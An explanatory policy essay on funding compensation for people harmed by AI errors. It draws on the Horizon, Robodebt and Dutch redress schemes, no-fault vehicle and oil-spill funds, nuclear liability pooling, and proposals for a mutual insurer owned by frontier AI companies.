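The Dutch flat payment of €30,000 reached many families quickly, which was its main purpose, but it did not shorten the queue because parents who received it were still entitled to a full assessment. Such a large payment also gave anyone who might qualify a good reason to apply, and officials then had to examine all the files. A fund for AI errors could avoid this by making the flat payment final for small losses and treating it as an advance for people who are badly hurt.

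People who urgently need money may accept too little as a final payment. A subpostmaster who lost a house as well as a business might take the fixed sum of £75,000 to pay this month's bills, but would have received £400,000 after an assessment. Early applicants to the Horizon Shortfall Scheme often accepted low offers without a lawyer. The government later raised small settlements to £75,000 and opened an appeals scheme, which had paid £17 million by July 2026.

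Lawyers make assessments fairer but also more expensive. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that running the Horizon schemes had cost £126.1 million in legal fees, not counting the claimants' own lawyers. Legal fees equalled 9% of the money paid in the large shortfall scheme, but 26% in the small, now closed scheme for overturned convictions, whose claims were far more complicated.

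The second Robodebt settlement has similar overheads. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. A$35 million of the compensation goes to the company that helped finance the appeal. If the administrator spends the full A$60 million, about a fifth of the total will go to administration, legal costs and that company. If everyone who registered qualified, the remaining A$440 million or so would come to about A$3,500 each. Any money left over goes back to the government.

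### Who paid?

Taxpayers, including some of the victims, paid for almost all of this redress. The New Daily reports that Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, far more than it was supposed to save. The officials and ministers responsible did not have to contribute to the compensation. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to help pay for the Horizon schemes, but there was no levy or other legal means to make it pay a share immediately.

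The cases are therefore weak evidence about how paying compensation changes a company's behaviour. They also show redress under unusually favourable conditions, because a government can borrow hundreds of millions of pounds, keep a scheme open for years and exempt the payments from tax. An AI start-up that had done the same harm would probably have gone bankrupt before the victims received their second settlement.

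### Reversing the decisions

For many victims, reversing the decision was worth more than compensation. Australia repaid A$751 million, more than the two settlements' combined A$587 million before any deductions for costs. It also dropped debts it had not yet collected. If a settlement had paid compensation but left the debts in place, some of the money would have gone back to the government as debt payments.

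Money cannot repair all the harm a conviction does. Convicted subpostmasters had trouble finding work and insurance, and neighbours thought they were thieves. They also could not claim full compensation for a wrongful conviction until a court had overturned it. Lord Beamish described a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998. According to Parallel Parliament, she received the letter overturning her conviction in early 2026, long after she and her husband had lost their thriving business.

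Appeals were too slow for hundreds of cases like this. By the end of 2023, the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then quashed most of the rest at once with an Act that took effect on 24 May 2024. Like a flat payment, the Act made it unnecessary to re-examine each case. It also had the same drawback, since it probably cleared a few people who had really stolen money. Ministers accepted this in order to clear everyone else.

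The Act left out prosecutions by the benefits department, which had taken about 100 subpostmasters to court with the Post Office's support. Officials were still slowly reviewing these cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

Dutch parents also needed their records corrected, because officials had put some of them on a list of suspected fraudsters. Many wanted to know why. The government has been giving parents copies of their files, but this has taken years. Parents who have been paid without an explanation may still wonder what the authorities have on record.

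Automated decisions are often easier to reverse in bulk than criminal convictions. Hospitals could run old scans through a corrected tool, and an employer could recheck old job applications and invite the people it had wrongly rejected to apply again. But the employer would need to have kept the applications, and someone would have to make it recheck them.

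## Can a fund and lawsuits be combined?

Taxpayers compensated the victims of Horizon, and ministers then had to hope that Fujitsu would contribute. A legislature can avoid this by deciding in advance who pays the victim first, who bears the cost in the end and who has to find out what went wrong.

### Pay first, recover later

Britain has settled these questions for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for death, injury and most property damage, but not for damage to the car. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. After settling with the victim, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer, but it must prove that liability.

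These rules took effect on 21 April 2021, according to the legal scholar James Goudkamp. They have had little practical use so far. Insurance Times (2026) reports that Waymo's cars began driving themselves in London only in April 2026, with a human in the driver's seat.

The Act protects strangers even when the car's owner is to blame. If the owner ignores a safety-critical software update and the car then hits a pedestrian, the insurer must pay the pedestrian and can then recover the money from the owner if the policy allows it. Pedestrians who were partly at fault receive less. The Act does not specify whether a car "causes" an accident when it drives faultlessly and someone runs into its path, so lawyers may still argue about how well it drove.

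A similar law for medical AI would make the hospital's insurer pay the patient with the missed tumour and then pursue the developer. The patient would still have to prove that the tool's error delayed treatment and that the delay harmed them. Legislators would also have to require someone to insure the tool, as they already do for cars.

In the United States, under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, people who lose property or earnings because of an oil spill normally claim first from the company responsible. If it has not settled within 90 days, they can sue it or claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays them and then bills the company. The fund does not cover bodily injuries. It can recover its money more easily than a British motor insurer because the company is strictly liable, so the fund has to prove where the oil came from but not that the crew was careless.

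In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that national compensation funds like the oil fund create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance. The oil fund's main income is a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The criticism is too harsh for spills where the fund can bill a solvent company. It is fairer when nobody can identify the spiller, when the spiller is bankrupt, or when the damage exceeds the legal limit on what the spiller owes.

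### When the payer cannot recover its money

A manufacturer owes a British motor insurer only what it would have owed the victim. The insurer must therefore prove the defect or carelessness that the victim did not have to prove, and it may not get the evidence. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the motor research centre Thatcham Research, told Insurance Times that the arrangement is "not going to work" as things stand, because no rule guarantees insurers access to a car's data after a crash. The manufacturer may have deleted the data by the time an insurer asks, or may hold them in a format that only its own engineers understand. Polly Sayers of the law firm HCR Law adds that manufacturers may refuse to hand over data to protect trade secrets.

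The British government accepts that insurers will need time-stamped records showing whether the self-driving system was active, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Its call for evidence on the subject closed in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. SHMA says the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is due to take full effect in 2027. Thatcham wants the detailed rules under the Act to give insurers a right to the data.

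In 2019, Australia's transport ministers agreed that existing motor injury insurance should cover people hurt by automated vehicles, but only after each state had reviewed how its insurers would recover the money from those at fault. The National Transport Commission's *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles* (2019) also recommended work on a legal framework for access to crash data. If insurers cannot recover what they pay out, motorists' premiums cover the cost of manufacturers' errors, and manufacturers have little financial reason to prevent more of them.

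A fund has some advantages over a victim in pursuing a developer. It has more money, it sees many similar injuries, and its staff learn which records to ask for. Suppose it has paid $300,000 to the patient with the missed tumour, and proving the developer's fault would cost $180,000. With an even chance of success, the fund would recover $150,000 on average, so it would lose money by trying. But if the same version of the tool had harmed 40 such patients, the fund would have paid $12 million. At the same odds, it could spend $600,000 on a thorough investigation and expect to recover $6 million.

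The fund would need a legal right to developers' records, because money and experience cannot replace missing evidence. It would also need a rule that developers keep those records for a minimum period and, as under the EU's product rules, a presumption against any developer that fails to produce them. Legislators could go further and make developers strictly liable to the fund, which would make recovery more like billing an oil company. Recourse would still be difficult for one-off errors by small companies, and useless against bankrupt ones.

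### Small claims to the fund, grave ones to court

The thresholds for suing under American no-fault car insurance vary by state. In Michigan, an injured person can generally sue a careless driver for pain and suffering only after a death, a serious impairment of a body function or permanent serious disfigurement. Massachusetts uses injury criteria too, but also allows such a claim once medical bills exceed $2,000. A fixed sum is easier to apply, but inflation lowers its real value, and it gives people a reason to run up medical bills until they can sue.

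If a fund handles claims below a set threshold and courts handle the rest, most claims can stay out of court even though most of the harm is still open to lawsuits. Suppose a scan tool injures 100 people a year. Ninety lose $20,000 each, and ten lose $2 million each. The fund would handle 90% of the claims for $1.8 million, while the other ten would account for $20 million, or 92% of the harm. The developer would still have reason to fear lawsuits over the most serious errors.

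The drawback is that the most seriously injured people would have to rely on lawsuits, which are slower and less certain. If only one of the ten won in court, the other nine would be worse off than someone with a minor injury. No-fault car insurance reduces this problem by paying basic medical costs and lost wages to everyone, including those who can sue. An AI fund could likewise pay everyone first, up to a limit, and let the seriously injured sue the developer for the rest. The fund would investigate only whether an injury qualified, and claimants' lawyers would investigate fault in the serious cases.

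### A choice between the award and a lawsuit

Under this arrangement, the injured person chooses between the fund and a lawsuit. The fund pays people who accept its award, and the defendant pays those who sue and win. People who can see the fund's offer before choosing, as vaccine claimants can, know what they would risk by suing, while those who must choose when they apply have to guess what the fund would offer.

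The fund for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 required families to give up the right to sue the airlines when they applied, before they had a final award. About 97% of eligible families of the dead joined, though their choice was not entirely free because Congress had also limited the airlines' liability. Some families who sued wanted to know how the hijackers had got on board, but nearly all of those cases settled before trial.

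If victims can choose between the fund and a lawsuit, the strongest cases may go to court. A patient with a $300,000 loss and an even chance of winning would receive about $100,000 on average after the lawyer's fee, so an offer of $200,000 from the fund would be much better. But if leaked test results showed that the developer had knowingly sold a dangerous tool, the patient might recover the full loss plus punitive damages by suing. Courts would then handle the worst conduct, and the fund would handle most ordinary errors. This division depends on victims learning about the conduct before they choose, so the fund should give each claimant its file on the error along with its offer. The fund should also be able to recover what it has paid if evidence of carelessness appears later.

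### The maker pays without fault

In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a different arrangement for highly automated vehicles. Manufacturers would be responsible for bodily injuries that arise from the operation of these cars, whether or not the car was defective. A fund financed by the manufacturers would pay the victims, who could no longer sue a manufacturer over the same injuries. Nobody would have to investigate fault to settle a claim.

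Like any levy, this one would give manufacturers a strong reason to prevent injuries only if each paid for those its own cars caused. Each would then also pay for some crashes that no reasonable design could have prevented. Abraham and Rabin were planning for a time when automated cars are common and, without their scheme, almost every crash would lead to a dispute about software.

The rule is harder to apply to the missed tumour. A car crash is a visible event and the victim was usually healthy beforehand, whereas the patient was already ill when the tool read the scan. If the developer had to pay for every tumour that grew after a clear scan, it would be insuring patients against cancer. The rule would have to cover only the harm from a delay that the tool caused, so the parties would still dispute causation. It would suit delivery robots and robotic surgery better than diagnostic software.

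### Immunity in return for audits

Some legislators would protect developers from lawsuits if they accept outside checks. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes SB 813, a California bill that would have shielded developers from injury claims if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the latest session. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers.

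As Haykel points out, immunity should in principle encourage companies to be open about their practices. The auditor investigates before anyone is hurt, so it might discover that the scan tool often misses tumours close to the heart. But if the auditor overlooks the problem, immunity alone leaves the patient without compensation. Legislators could therefore make membership of a compensation fund another condition of immunity, as Pearl's proposal for self-driving cars does. The fund would pay victims first, and its members would cover the cost through levies.

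If developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one. Lawsuits normally provide a second check when auditors fail, but immunity removes that check. A government agency could assign the auditors instead, and a developer that hid test results from them should lose its immunity. Even then, this arrangement requires the most trust in officials and auditors, because nobody else could force the developer to produce its documents.

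| Combination | What the injured person must prove | Who gets paid | Pressure on developers | Information about errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay first, recover later** | That the AI caused the harm, but not fault | Most people who claim, because an insurer or fund owes the money | Strong if the payer can recover from them, weak if it cannot get the evidence | Good if the payer has a right to the logs, since it sees many similar cases |
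| **Threshold** | Causation for small claims, a full legal case for grave ones | Small claimants reliably, grave ones with more risk | Fairly strong, because most of the harm can still lead to lawsuits | Courts can obtain documents in grave cases, but small errors may go unexamined |
| **Choice of award or lawsuit** | Causation at the fund, fault or a defect in court | Most people who claim, and those with strong evidence may get more | Strong for gross carelessness, but otherwise depends on the levy | Some documents emerge in court, but few if almost everyone accepts the award |
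| **Maker pays without fault** | That the injury arose from the product's use | Everyone with a covered injury, if the makers pay in advance | Strong if each maker pays for its own products | Claims show the maker where harm occurs, but there is no public hearing |
| **Immunity, audits and a fund** | Causation | People with covered injuries, who cannot seek more in court | Depends on the auditors and the levy, since no lawsuit backs them up | Auditors can find faults early, but victims and the public may learn little |

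For the patient with the missed tumour, the most promising option looks to be having an insurer pay first and then recover the money from the developer, provided that the insurer has a right to the developer's logs. The patient is paid by a solvent insurer, and the technical dispute is left to two organisations that can afford it. A wrongly rejected job applicant would benefit only if legislators extended the rule to financial losses without injury or property damage, which neither the British Act nor Abraham and Rabin's plan covers.

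### How nuclear companies share a disaster

All of these combinations assume that someone can pay, but a catastrophe may cost more than the company responsible and its insurer have. The Price-Anderson Act, an American nuclear law, deals with this by dividing the cost of an accident into layers and making the whole industry contribute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the amounts below, which match the regulations in force in August 2026 in eCFR's *Title 10*.

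| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurance** | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| **Shared assessment** | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| **Surcharge** | The same owners | Up to 5% more, about $750 million in total |
| **Anything beyond** | Nobody automatically | Congress decides whether to provide relief |

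The shared assessment is collected only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls it a system of industry self-insurance. Each operator must show every year that it could pay, for example with a bond or a letter of credit. If an operator defaults, the commission can pay on its behalf, claim the money back and suspend its licence. But no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year for a single accident. The industry would therefore contribute at most about $2.3 billion a year, so collecting the full shared layer would take more than six years.

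Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims still bring legal claims rather than apply to a no-fault fund, although operators must give up most of their defences after the most serious accidents. The Act mainly ensures that there is money to pay claims. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Despite the prompt early payments, the last lawsuit did not end until 2003, 24 years after the accident.

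Sharing the cost also gives companies a reason to watch each other. Reddy explains that American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which polices safety within the industry, partly because another operator's negligence could cost them money. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of coverage, also has engineers. It regularly inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds, according to Trout.

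### Losses beyond every layer

Suppose a nuclear accident did $100 billion of damage. The three layers would cover about $16 billion. Victims could not recover the rest through lawsuits, because the Act limits what the companies owe. Without that limit, victims could pursue the operator until it was bankrupt, but this would probably raise only a small part of the remaining $84 billion. A no-fault fund would have the same problem once it had spent its reserves, because changing what victims must prove does not add money to pay them. Only a government could cover the rest, and it would be deciding after the disaster, when its own finances might be in trouble.

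AI would be harder to insure in this way. Ninety-five reactors share the nuclear assessment, and most would probably still be selling electricity after an accident at one of them. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and five of them would each have to pay $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's shared layer, possibly after the disaster had destroyed demand for their products. A flaw shared by several models could bankrupt several contributors at once. No form of compensation would help after a catastrophe that killed most people.

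Insurers are not ready to cover all the harm AI could cause. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (reported in Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson found in a September RAND report that most American insurers have not stated whether their ordinary policies cover AI losses (reported in Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). A victim may therefore learn only after an accident whether the responsible company was insured.

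Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few of them might cover a frontier developer for up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail above $500 million. The average nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.22%. Catastrophic AI cover would cost roughly 27 to 45 times as much per dollar of protection, partly because insurers have decades of nuclear records and almost none for frontier AI.

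### An insurer owned by the AI companies

If ordinary insurers will not cover the risk, AI companies could insure each other. Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani proposed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). The mutual would enforce safety standards, pool the companies' safety research and have them review each other's incidents. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong.

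Kvist, Dattani and Trout all have a commercial interest in the subject. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance and safety standards for AI agents, and Trout works there. AIUC is betting that insurers will do for AI what they did for fire safety and car crash tests (Fortune, 2025). A law requiring AI companies to buy cover would enlarge the market for such services. Trout's earlier research is somewhat independent because he completed it before joining AIUC and without its money, according to a disclosure in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

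A mutual has good precedents. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, recounts how Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia Contributionship of 1752, America's first fire insurance mutual, encouraged people to build in brick. Trout finds that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making their customers safer. The members know the technology, and each loses money if another is careless. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, giving it expertise that ordinary insurers lack.

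Companies are unlikely to form a mutual unprompted, so Trout would require the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. An in-house insurer would not count because it would have little reason to challenge its parent company. If the developers failed to set up a mutual, the government could force ordinary insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price. An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), argues that the developer alone should be liable for such events, up to a limit and without proof of fault. This liability would also apply to events that could easily have become catastrophes.

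The most serious objection is capture, because the companies that the mutual is supposed to discipline would own it and might prefer low premiums and lenient standards. Trout concedes that the problem is worse under negligence law, where a mutual that raised the industry's usual standard of care would increase its members' liability. Under strict liability, lower standards would not reduce what the members owed, so the mutual would save money only by preventing harm.

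Trout also responds to the worry that insurers would lobby against wider liability, citing a study that found little evidence that insurers influenced American injury law reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. That is only mildly reassuring, because a mutual owned by some of the world's richest companies would have far more political power than a typical insurer.

Collusion is another risk, because engineers from rival companies who review each other's incidents could learn about unreleased models and planned launches. If developers needed the mutual's cover to operate, its members could keep out a newcomer by setting a very high premium or a standard that only they could meet. Competition authorities would have to specify what members may share, and any company denied cover would need a quick way to appeal to someone outside the industry.

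Peer pressure might also be weaker than the nuclear example suggests. If one member's carelessness caused a $2 billion loss and five members shared it equally, the careless member would pay $400 million and the other four would pay $1.6 billion between them. The others would have good reason to supervise that member, but they could do so only if they could see what it was doing and outvote it. Higher premiums for riskier members would help. But insurers have struggled to judge individual companies' technology even in ordinary computer security, and Trout accepts that premiums for AI might depend mostly on crude measures such as a company's size.

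A government could reduce these risks by putting independent directors on the mutual's board and requiring it to send every incident review to a regulator. The regulator would also need the power to block the release of a dangerous model, because five companies could agree to insure a risk that would fall mostly on everyone else.
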